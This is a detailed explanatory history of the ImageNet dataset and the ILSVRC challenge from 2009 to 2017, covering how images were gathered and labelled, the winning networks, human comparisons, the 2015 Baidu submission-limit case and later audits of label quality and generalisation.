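# ImageNet and the ILSVRC Challenge, 2009–2017: How They Were Built, What They Changed and What Audits Found

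## How ImageNet was built

ImageNet is a database of photographs sorted by the objects they show. Its categories are English nouns, such as "husky" and "grand piano", and at its largest it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton University, started the project in 2007. She, her doctoral student Jia Deng and four colleagues presented a first version in 2009. Computer vision researchers use it mainly for image classification, in which a program has to name the object in a photograph.

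Programs of this kind learn from examples. Researchers supply photographs with the correct names attached, called labels, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. A high score on those same photographs proves little, because the program may have memorised their quirks, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore divide their images into three sets. The program learns from the training set, and the researchers compare versions of it on the validation set. Each choice they make from those comparisons also tunes the program slightly to the validation images, so they keep a separate test set for the final score.

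Li's group ran the ILSVRC contest from 2010 to 2017 on 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. From 2012 it had about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers took the training images from ImageNet, gathered new images by the same method for validation and testing, and divided the new images at random between those two sets. After the first year, the organisers kept the test labels hidden.

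### Why Li wanted more data

Earlier collections were either small or unchecked. Li had built one of the small ones, Caltech 101, as a doctoral student. It had about 9,000 images in 101 categories. PASCAL VOC, an annual contest that began in 2005, had 20 categories and, in its 2010 edition, 19,737 images. 80 Million Tiny Images was far larger, but its makers entered words into image search engines and saved the results at 32 by 32 pixels without having people check them. In the paper that introduced ImageNet, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) estimated that only 10–25% of the images in a typical Tiny Images category were clean.

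Most researchers at the time were trying to improve recognition through better algorithms. Li reasoned that even the best algorithm would fail on new photographs if its training data did not reflect the variety of the real world, as Li and Krishna later explained in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (2022). Dogs differ by breed, pose, camera angle and background, and programs built on hand-designed templates could not handle all of this variation. To gauge the scale required, Li used an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that a person recognises roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Colleagues were doubtful. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had "taken this idea way too far", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (2024), which draws on Li's memoir.

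These accounts all date from after ImageNet had succeeded. The 2009 paper is more cautious. It opens with the problem of indexing and retrieving the growing number of images online, and lists training and benchmarking among several hoped-for uses. It also describes a small test of the idea, in which Deng and colleagues took photographs of 16 kinds of animal from another collection, Caltech 256, and had a program name each one by finding similar images in ImageNet. With everything shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, images that people had checked gave better results than raw search results. A method that compared local details at full resolution did better still. It did worse when limited to 100 images per category, but still beat the 32-by-32 comparison, which used the entire set. More data helped, but so did sharper images and a better method, so the experiment gives no reason to rank data above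 algorithms.

### Taking the categories from WordNet

Li took her list of objects from WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller began at Princeton in 1985. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had worked on WordNet for 20 years, had the office next to Li's (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*).

WordNet's basic unit is the synset (short for "synonym set"), a group of words or phrases that share one meaning, with a short definition. For example, "racer", "race car" and "racing car" form a single synset, according to the blog post *Random Ramblings on ImageNet* (2011). A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money are different categories. Labels from the ESP game, an earlier project in which two players tried to type matching words for the same picture, did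 not distinguish between meanings, so "bank" could refer to either kind. Players also tended to type everyday words such as "bird" more often than specific ones such as "sparrow", so the finer categories had few images.

WordNet also links each synset to broader ones. A husky is a working dog, which is a dog, a canine, a carnivore, a placental and a mammal. A photograph filed under "husky" can therefore also serve as a photograph of a dog, so the database can divide dogs into fine categories (147 in 2009) and still supply images for "dog" as a whole. Deng and colleagues tested one use of these links by training a separate recogniser for every mammal synset, then scoring "dog" by the strongest response from the dog recogniser or any recogniser below it in the tree. At nearly all levels, this worked better than using each recogniser alone. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, a talk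 marking the end of the contest, acknowledged that relatively few researchers had used the hierarchy.

### Collecting candidate images

Deng and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 good photographs for each synset. They worked from an earlier estimate that about 10% of image search results were correct, which implies 5,000 to 10,000 candidates per synset. But a search engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query.

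The team therefore ran more queries for each synset. It used several search engines (a poster by the ImageNet team names Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr) and searched for every synonym in the synset. It then added words from broader synsets to the queries if those words also appeared in the synset's own definition. WordNet defines "whippet" as a small slender dog of greyhound type, so the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". Finally, it translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the WordNets in those languages. After the team removed duplicates, the average synset had over 10,000 candidate images.

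Individual synsets varied widely around these averages. A set of slides by Li (2010), *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, gives figures for about 1,180 mammal synsets. "Humankind" had 118,500 candidate images, while the fossil primate *Algeripithecus minutus* had 90. On average, 26% of the candidates for a mammal were correct, well above the 10% estimate, but the share ranged from 80% for the bottlenose dolphin to 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

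Search engines also tend to return uncluttered pictures with the object in the centre. To measure how varied ImageNet's images were, Deng and colleagues averaged the images in a synset pixel by pixel and recorded the file size of the result. Varied images average out to a grey blur, which compresses to a small file. For the four animals they compared, ImageNet was more varied than Caltech 101 by this measure. Its variety was comparable to that of Caltech 256, which was designed to be varied.

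### Checking the images by vote

People then had to check every candidate image. Li first hired Princeton undergraduates, but the estimated workload was discouraging. In her slides, Li assumed 40,000 synsets, 10,000 candidates for each, three people per image and a rate of two images a second. At that rate, the work would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years for one person working without a break. The team next considered letting algorithms do part of the selection, but decided against it because they thought a dataset made by machine could only be as good as the algorithms available at the time.

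The solution was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, which Li's team discovered in the summer of 2008. The project had no images that July and 3 million by December. Li and Deng count 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010, while Li and Krishna give about 50,000, also from 167 countries, between 2007 and 2009. A 2007 start does not fit Li's own slides, which list more than 25,000 workers for 2008 and 2009. Wired (2019) reported that the workers judged 160 million candidate images. If so, about one in eleven ended up in the database.

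A worker saw a page of candidate images with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on the images that contained the object. The team told workers to accept an image even if the object was partly hidden, appeared more than once or was in a cluttered scene. Some workers skipped the definition, which mattered for a synset such as "keyboard" in the sense of a board with hooks for keys. The team added a short quiz on the definition to catch them.

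Workers also disagreed honestly. Six of them looked at three possible Burmese cats: they were unanimous on one, split four to two on another and three to three on the last. A fixed number of votes would have wasted money on easy categories or let errors into hard ones, so the team set the number separately for each synset. It first drew a random sample of the synset's candidates and had at least ten workers vote on each. From those votes it calculated how likely an image was to be good after any given combination of yes and no. For every remaining image it then went on collecting votes until the confidence score passed a set threshold. Deng and colleagues printed the scores for two synsets:

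| Yes votes | No votes | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The paper does not state the confidence threshold. One yes vote for "cat" gives a confidence of 0.85, so if the threshold was 0.95, the image would go to a second worker. A second yes raises the confidence to 0.97, and the image would enter the database. A no lowers it to 0.46. A yes from a third worker then brings it back only to 0.85, so the image would need at least one more vote.

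For "Burmese cat", three yes votes out of three give a confidence of only 0.90. The table stops there, but the effect of more votes can be roughly estimated. The third yes raised the odds that the image was good from about 4.9:1 to 9:1. If each further yes multiplied the odds by the same factor, a fourth would bring confidence to about 0.94 and a fifth to about 0.97. Five workers would then have to agree, which fits the paper's remark that "Burmese cat" might need five. Understanding AI reports that Li's budget paid for three people to look at each image in the final set. Under this rule, three is most plausibly an average.

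Deng and colleagues give no formula for the confidence score. The procedure's only measure of correctness is the ten or more votes on the sample, so the score presumably estimates how a larger group of workers would vote. It cannot reveal a mistake that most workers make, such as labeling another brown cat a Burmese.

### What the accuracy checks measured

The team checked the finished labels twice. For the 2009 paper, it drew 80 synsets at random from different depths of the mammal and vehicle branches and asked an independent group of people to verify every image in them. On average, 99.7% of the images were correct. Later, Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found 5 errors, so 99.7% were again correct. With so few errors, the estimate is imprecise, and the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1% and 0.8%.

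Both figures measure precision, the share of images filed under a name that contain the named object. The workers had been asked only whether that object was present, not whether the photograph contained anything else or whether another category would describe it better. A picture of a desk filed under "computer keyboard" counts as correct if a keyboard is in it, even if a monitor takes up most of the frame. This standard is sensible for a database meant to illustrate nouns, but it is a weaker guarantee for a contest that records one label per image and marks other answers wrong. The organisers knew that the labelling was incomplete, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010* (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010) gives this as a reason for allowing each program five guesses. Later audits had a broader scope and found many more problems.

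The first check also covered only mammals and vehicles. These are concrete things that look fairly consistent, so a high score on them is little evidence about the categories of people, some of them offensive, that later drew criticism.

### How large it became

The 2009 version had 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets, from 12 branches of WordNet including fish, furniture, tools and flowers. Mammals and birds made up almost half of the images. Over half of the synsets had more than 500 images, but about a fifth had very few. Some of these had few images available online, such as "vespertilian bat", and others were concepts that are hard to show in a photograph, such as "two-year-old horse".

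Deng and colleagues planned to collect roughly 50 million images in about 50,000 synsets within two years. The final database has 14,197,122 images, 28% of the planned number, and 21,841 synsets, 44% of the planned number. The larger targets in the 2009 paper and in Li's 2010 slides suggest that the synset count reflects how far the collecting got. Understanding AI instead describes the 22,000 or so categories as what remained after Li removed verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns from WordNet. The ImageNet website still displays the full total, although the team has since withdrawn 2,702 categories of people.

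Most researchers have worked with only a small part of ImageNet. Li and Deng observed in 2017 that most projects still trained on about 1 million images, roughly the size of the ILSVRC training set.

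## Running the challenge, 2010–2017, and what it changed

### Categories, tasks and rules

The organisers chose ILSVRC's 1,000 categories so that none was an ancestor of another in WordNet's hierarchy. The list could not include both "dog" and "Siberian husky", for example. For the 2010 contest they drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand, as Russakovsky and colleagues describe. In 2011 they changed 321 categories, partly to remove ones that are hard to draw a box around, such as "New Zealand beach". The list last changed in 2012, when they replaced another 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120.

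Classification was the original task and remained the best known. The localization task, introduced in 2011, also required a program to draw a box around one example of the object. The detection task, introduced in 2013, required it to find every object in a photograph that belonged to any of 200 categories, with penalties for misses, duplicates and false alarms.

Teams had about four months between the release of the images and the deadline. They ran their programs on the test images and uploaded a text file of answers, which the organisers compared with the hidden labels. Outside the contest period, researchers could score new programs on an automatic server, but only twice a week. The organisers set this limit to stop teams from tuning their programs to the test images.

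### Why programs had five guesses

The five guesses made up for the incomplete labelling. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A program has no way of telling which fruit the label refers to, so the organisers accepted an answer if any of the five guesses matched:

top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

Here N is the number of test images, Cᵢ is the recorded label of image i, and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the program's five guesses. The function d is 0 if a guess matches the label and 1 otherwise. The minimum over the five guesses is 0 if any of them is correct, so the formula gives the share of images with no correct guess. Random guessing would produce an error of 99.5%.

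The organisers at first used two other measures. Top-1 error counts only the program's most confident guess. Hierarchical error uses WordNet to penalise a program more for mistaking a dog for a container ship than for mixing up two breeds. All three measures ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error. This measure is lenient, because a program shown a clear photograph of a single dog can list five similar breeds and be marked correct if one of them is right. Top-1 accuracy, which later papers usually emphasise, is stricter, but it counts "apple" as wrong for the strawberry photograph.

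### The winning scores

The organisers' closing slides, Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, chart the lowest classification error for each year. With the winners' names and more exact figures, the results for entries trained only on the supplied images are:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Type of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Hand-designed features, linear classifier |
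| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% | Hand-designed features, linear classifier |
| 2012 | AlexNet (entered as SuperVision) | 16.4% | Convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Convolutional networks |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | Convolutional networks |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% | Convolutional networks |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | Convolutional networks |
| 2017 | SENet (entered as WMW) | 2.25% | Convolutional networks |

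Trimps-Soushen, a team from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, won the 2016 classification task with an error of 2.991%. The runner-up, ResNeXt, had 3.031%, a difference of about 40 images in 100,000. Some accounts name CUImage as the 2016 winner, but the results published by ImageNet show that it won the detection task and do not list it under classification.

The first three rows are not strictly comparable, because the categories changed in 2011 and 2012. The averages also hide wide differences between categories. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result on each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014. Accuracy was 100% on 121 categories, including "red fox", but only 59% on the hardest. Difficult categories included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant".

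### What AlexNet did differently

Before 2012, the leading programs worked in two stages. Researchers designed formulas that turned a photograph into a long list of numbers, called features, and a learning algorithm then fitted a fairly simple classifier to those numbers. ISI, the University of Tokyo team that came second in 2012, still worked this way. Its program measured properties such as the direction of edges in small patches across the image. It then summarised the patches in a Fisher vector, a list that records how they differ from typical patches. For each category, a linear classifier multiplied every number in the list by a learned weight and added the results. The program guessed the categories with the highest totals.

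Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had their program, AlexNet, learn the features as well. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. It has five layers of filters, each working on the output of the layer before, so later layers can respond to more complex patterns. Three more layers combine the results into a score for each of the 1,000 categories. According to the team's summary, published by ImageNet (2012), the network has 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from raw pixel values.

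A network of this size was slow to train and prone to overfitting. Training took about a week even on two graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. To reduce overfitting, the team used dropout, then a new technique, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The remaining units have to produce a useful answer without them, so the network cannot depend on a few units that happen to fit the training images.

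With only the supplied training images, AlexNet's error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for ISI. The 15.3% often given for AlexNet belongs to a separate entry for which the team used extra training images from the full ImageNet database. AlexNet's lead on equal data was therefore just under 10 percentage points, while second, third and fourth place were within one point of each other. In an analysis published by ImageNet, the organisers found that AlexNet did better than ISI on nearly all categories.

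Progress with hand-designed features had slowed. ISI's 26.2% error rate in 2012 was slightly worse than XRCE's winning 25.8% the year before, though the added dog breeds may have made the 2012 task harder. The number of teams had also dropped, from 11 in 2010 to 4 in 2011 and 6 in 2012.

### Deeper networks

The next winners kept the convolutional design and mostly added layers. GoogLeNet, which won in 2014, applied filters of several sizes side by side and compressed the data between layers, which let its designers make the network deeper and wider without a large increase in computation. The University of Oxford's VGG team came second that year with networks of up to 19 layers.

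Adding more layers to ordinary networks eventually made them do worse, even on their own training images. This ruled out overfitting as the cause; the training procedure was failing to find good settings for so many layers. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft got around this with ResNet, which has connections that carry a block's input past its layers and add it to their output. If the input is x and the layers compute F(x), the block passes on x + F(x). The layers then only have to learn a correction to x, and if no correction is useful, the block can leave x almost unchanged by keeping F(x) near zero. This design let the team train a network of 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.

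SENet, the 2017 winner, added a small component that adjusts the strength of each filter's output according to the content of the whole image.

### Data, hardware or method?

All the 2012 teams had the same 1.28 million training images, so data cannot explain why AlexNet beat ISI. The classification images then stayed fixed while better methods and more computing power, which the contest did not limit, cut the winning error from 16.4% to 2.25%. The contest results therefore support a more limited claim than popular histories often make when they treat AlexNet's win as proof of Li's bet on data.

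Extra data helped the leading classification entries only modestly. AlexNet's error rate fell from 16.4% to 15.3%, and part of that gain probably came from averaging more networks. Clarifai's fell from 11.7% to 11.2% in 2013. In 2017, a team from the National University of Singapore and the company Qihoo 360 added images from more ImageNet categories and about 33,000 of its own, and its error rate fell from 2.74% to 2.71%.

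The detection task allows a more direct comparison of new data and new methods, because its training set grew between 2013 and 2014. Scores are in mean average precision, which rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the score of the University of Amsterdam's 2013 system rose from 22.6% to 26.3% when it was trained on the larger set. The group's improved 2014 system, trained on the same data, reached 32.0%. In this case the new method contributed more than the new data.

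AlexNet may still have needed a large dataset. The team needed dropout to control overfitting even with 1.28 million images, and the earlier PASCAL VOC contest had only about 20,000. But no team in the contest trained the same network on progressively smaller sets, so the results do not show how much data was enough. Li and Deng cite Chen Sun and colleagues (2017), who found that each tenfold increase in training data brought a similar gain on vision tasks.

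The effect of hardware is the hardest of the three to isolate. Graphics processors made AlexNet's training practical, but they were not enough on their own. The Amsterdam team had already used one in 2011 to train a classifier on hand-designed features, and its error was 31.0%. The most defensible reading is that a large dataset and fast processors made a network of this size workable, and that the Toronto team differed from the others in choosing to train one. In their closing talk, the organisers Li and Deng listed the return of neural networks among the contest's "unexpected outcomes".

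### How the approach spread

Other researchers quickly switched to convolutional networks. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of entries used these networks. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams used them.

The networks were also useful for other tasks. The early layers of a trained network detect edges, textures and simple shapes, which help with most kinds of image. Researchers can therefore take a network trained on ImageNet, replace its final layer and continue training it on a smaller set of images for a new task. This is called fine-tuning, and the original training is called pre-training. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) describes an early example, in which New York University's OverFeat team pre-trained a network on the classification images before training it for detection. By 2014, most teams in the detection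 track that allowed outside data were using the classification images for extra training.

This practice made it important to know whether networks that scored higher on ImageNet also did better on other datasets. Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le tested this in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019), using 16 networks and 12 other image classification datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other datasets was 0.96 when they fine-tuned the networks, and 0.99 when they kept the networks fixed and trained only a new classifier on top. However, pre-training on ImageNet gave little benefit on two small datasets that required networks to distinguish similar classes.

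Most of those 12 datasets were also research benchmarks, often built from web photographs much like ImageNet's. Alex Fang, Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt ran a harder test in *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (2023), using six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures or classifying satellite images. The networks' top-1 accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 57% to 83%, but on several of the six datasets a higher ImageNet score did not reliably mean a better result. An ImageNet score is therefore a good guide to performance on similar photographs and a weaker one for specialised images.

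### Were the programs better than people?

ResNet's 3.57% error rate led to widespread claims that computers now recognised images better than humans. The human error rate in this comparison, 5.1%, comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in Li's group. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, choosing up to five categories for each from a list of all 1,000, with 13 example photographs beside each name. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same images was 6.8%. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.022, meaning that a gap at least this large in the human's favour would arise about 2% of the time if the two were equally accurate.

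A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, had an error rate of 12.0% on 258 test images, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Almost half of the annotator's mistakes occurred because they didn't notice that the correct category was on the list. The "human" score therefore depends heavily on practice.

Karpathy's mistakes also differed from GoogLeNet's. About 37% of his involved fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another 24% came from overlooking a category. GoogLeNet more often misclassified small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or sculptures of objects. If more practice had removed all of Karpathy's mistakes of these two kinds, which is optimistic, about 30 errors would remain in 1,500 images, an error rate of 2.0%, which is lower than even SENet's.

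Karpathy's 5.1% error rate was based on 1,500 images, so its uncertainty is roughly one percentage point either way. ResNet's lead over him was larger than that, so sampling error does not explain it. But the comparison tested one person's ability to match labels from a fixed list that includes 120 dog breeds, not human vision in general.

### The Baidu case

By 2015 the leading scores were so close that small advantages mattered. The Chinese company Baidu reported an error of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). On 19 May, ImageNet (2015) announced that an unnamed group had used multiple accounts to get around the limit of two test submissions a week.

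In a follow-up statement on 2 June, ImageNet (2015) identified the group as a team from Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48 over that period. The organisers said the team's results might not be comparable with other teams' results, and asked the team to stay out of the contest and off the server for 12 months.

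They gave two reasons why the limit matters. A team that submits many nearly identical programs can report only the best score, and it can use the test scores to decide what to develop next. On 100,000 images, a score near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submitted 200 equally good programs whose errors were independent, the best would beat the average by about 0.18 points by luck, close to Baidu's lead of 0.22 over Google. Real variants of one program make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from luck would be smaller, but using the scores to guide development could add a further gain.

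Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised and called the excess submissions a mistake in a message that the organisers published with their statement. Baidu dismissed Wu after an internal inquiry. Wu then told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the accusation of cheating was "completely baseless".

### Why the contest ended

By 2017 there was little room left for improvement in classification. According to the results published by ImageNet, 11 teams submitted 38 classification entries using the supplied data that year, and 29 of those entries, from nine teams, had a top-5 error below 5%. The widely repeated claim that 29 of 38 teams exceeded 95% accuracy mistakes entries for teams. Participation across all tasks also fell, from 172 entries in 2016 to 115 in 2017, by Park and colleagues' count.

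The organisers held a final workshop in July 2017, and ImageNet (2017) announced that the classification and localization, detection, and video challenges would move to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Li and Deng presented the move as a way to reach Kaggle's members, who numbered more than one million.

The organisers had also planned a harder successor, which never took place. New Scientist reported in April 2017 that they intended to launch it in 2018 and that programs would classify 3D objects using natural language, with possible uses in robot navigation and augmented reality. The organisers expected a smaller dataset, because 3D data costs more to label than photographs.

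## Checking the scores with new images and corrected labels

Most published ImageNet scores come from the same 50,000 validation images, whose labels have been public since 2012. Researchers can test programs on them as often as they like, with no submission limit like the one Baidu broke. Years of tuning could therefore have fitted programs to these photographs, and any errors in the labels would also distort the scores. Researchers collected new photographs to check for the first problem and relabelled the old ones to check for the second.

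### A second test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to build ImageNetV2, which comes in three versions of 10,000 photographs each, ten per category. The team searched Flickr for photographs uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with instructions based on the original ones. At least ten workers judged each photograph. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of those workers who said it belonged to the category.

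The team also mixed original validation images into the grids, so it had selection frequencies for both old and new images. For the main version, it matched the distribution of these frequencies within each category. If 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range. The team then reviewed the selected images and removed any it judged to be wrongly labelled.

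Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs. The best program dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the more than 60 programs barely changed, and ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet 64th.

### Was it overfitting?

Recht and colleagues split the change in error rate into three parts:

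L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is a program's error rate, S is the original test images and S′ the new ones. D and D′ stand for all the photographs that the original and the repeated procedure could have produced. The three parts are:

- **Adaptivity gap** (L_S − L_D): the program scores too well on the original images because researchers tuned it to them.
- **Distribution gap** (L_D − L_D′): the repeated procedure produces harder or easier photographs than the original one.
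- **Sampling gap** (L_D′ − L_S′): the particular photographs in the new set happen to be harder or easier than is typical for the procedure. Recht and colleagues call this the generalization gap.

With 10,000 photographs, the 95% margin of error is at most about one point either way, so sampling cannot explain the drop. The other two gaps are impossible to separate for a single program, so the team compared many. Its top-1 results lie close to a straight line, with both accuracies in percent:

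acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2

AlexNet scored 56.5% on the original images, so the formula predicts 1.11 × 56.5 − 20.2 = 42.5% on the new ones. The measured score was 44.0%. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original images, so the formula predicts 66.7% on the new ones. The measured score was 67.0%.

The slope of 1.11 is evidence against overfitting. It means that each additional point on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. Later programs came from more rounds of tuning on the validation images, so if their gains were partly due to that tuning, each additional point would have come with less than a point on the new images. Overfitting could still have lowered every program's score on the new images by about the same number of points, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope. To detect that, researchers would need a second test set drawn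 from exactly the same pool as the first.

A slope above 1 also does not require later programs to be more robust. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which every photograph has a difficulty, every program has a skill, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. If the new photographs are harder on average but equally varied, the model gives:

Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = Φ⁻¹(acc_orig) − d

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and d is the added difficulty. Setting d to 0.34 gives 43.0% for AlexNet and 67.1% for ResNet-152, both close to the measured scores. The same increase in difficulty lowers AlexNet's score more because more photographs lie near the limit of its ability. Harder photographs alone could therefore produce the observed slope.

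### Why the new photographs were harder

The other two versions of ImageNetV2 use the same pool of candidates but favour photographs that more workers selected. Recht and colleagues report these average changes from the original validation set:

| How the team chose photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
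| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

Choosing different photographs, all of which had passed the team's review, thus changed average accuracy by about 14 points. But selection frequency was not an accurate guide to difficulty. The version at 0.85 should have been easier than the original set, which averaged only 0.71, but it was harder.

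In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues attribute most of the drop to noise in these measurements. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a photograph. Suppose an original image and a new candidate both have a measured selection rate of 0.75. Many Flickr candidates fit their category poorly, so the candidate's rate is more likely to be too high. The original image had already passed ImageNet's own vote, so its rate is more likely to be too low. Matching images by measured rate therefore tends to pair a clearer original with a less clear new photograph.

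In a simplified version of this argument, the matched set mixes ordinary candidates with photographs as clear as the originals. The share of ordinary candidates is (α + β)/(n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per photograph and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. If α = β = 2, for example, the share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues then measured selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per photograph. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had found 71% and 73%. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom's team admitted only workers with good records, but the original images now scored higher than the new ones. In a further test on the raw data from Recht's team, matching with five votes per image instead of ten widened the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points,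 as expected under the noise explanation.

After correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remain unexplained. Two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points unexplained, so the remainder depends on the method. The corrected slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, which means later programs no longer have a clear advantage on the new photographs, but there is still no sign that their gains failed to carry over.

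### Was the scoring at fault?

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much of the drop to the scoring. They estimate that about 48% of ImageNetV2's photographs fit more than one of the 1,000 categories, compared with about 16% of the validation set. Programs would therefore be marked wrong more often on the new set for giving a valid label other than the recorded one. When Anzaku and colleagues accepted any valid label, the accuracy gap for 315 programs shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and it was below one point for 78 of them.

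The two percentages come from different labelling projects, which weakens the comparison. The validation labels come from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), by Lucas Beyer and colleagues, while the ImageNetV2 labels come from an earlier project by Anzaku's own group. If the ImageNetV2 project was more thorough, it would have found more images with multiple correct labels and given programs more ways to be right on that set.

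The difference appears much smaller in a project where the same people labelled both sets. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) relabelled about 40,000 photographs from the two sets for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Anzaku and colleagues cite the team's multi-label rates as 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for the validation set, based on samples of 1,000. But the Shankar paper gives 18.2% for the 20,000 validation images the team reviewed.

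Shankar and colleagues also tested people. Five of the researchers practised on the categories, wrote a guide to telling them apart and then labelled 1,000 photographs from each set. They gave one answer per photograph, and any valid label counted as correct. Under this scoring, all the programs still lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2, and the best fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. Each person's accuracy changed by less than one point, and the most accurate person scored 97.3% on ImageNet and 96.5% on ImageNetV2. Three of the five had seen the photographs more than six months earlier, but the scores of the two who had not were just as stable.

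Missing labels therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it. The new photographs are harder for programs but not noticeably harder for trained people. Workers may be less likely to select a cluttered photograph, so the noise and scoring explanations may overlap, and their effects cannot simply be added.

### Earlier corrections to the labels

Beyer and colleagues had collected their labels to find out whether recent progress was real. They report in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that newer programs' gains were substantially smaller on the corrected labels than on the original ones. Guo notes in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) that Curtis Northcutt and colleagues audited ten test sets in 2021 and showed that label errors can change how programs rank. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the remaining errors of a few leading programs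 and concluded that nearly half were not errors.

Nikita Kisel and colleagues found in 2024 that some category names do not match their photographs. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, gives the example of "tiger cat", which contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

### ReImageNet

That 2026 paper, published in August by a team at the Czech Technical University in Prague, presents ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images. The team trained seven annotators, who worked through 97 groups of related categories so that they did not have to keep all 1,000 categories in mind. Before labelling a group, they looked through its photographs, consulted reference sites and wrote a working definition of each category.

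The annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to one of the 1,000 categories and stood out at first viewing. They had first marked every visible object, but stopped because the result depended on how far each person zoomed in. For each image, software suggested boxes and 20 possible categories, which the annotators could accept or ignore. In a second pass, still under way at publication, they were checking their work against suggestions from multimodal language models, which process images and text.

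Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Their counts show how the figure arises:

| Categories found in the image | Images | Original label correct | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 31,448 | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| More than one | 16,666 | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None of the 1,000 | 1,886 | 0 | 1,886 |
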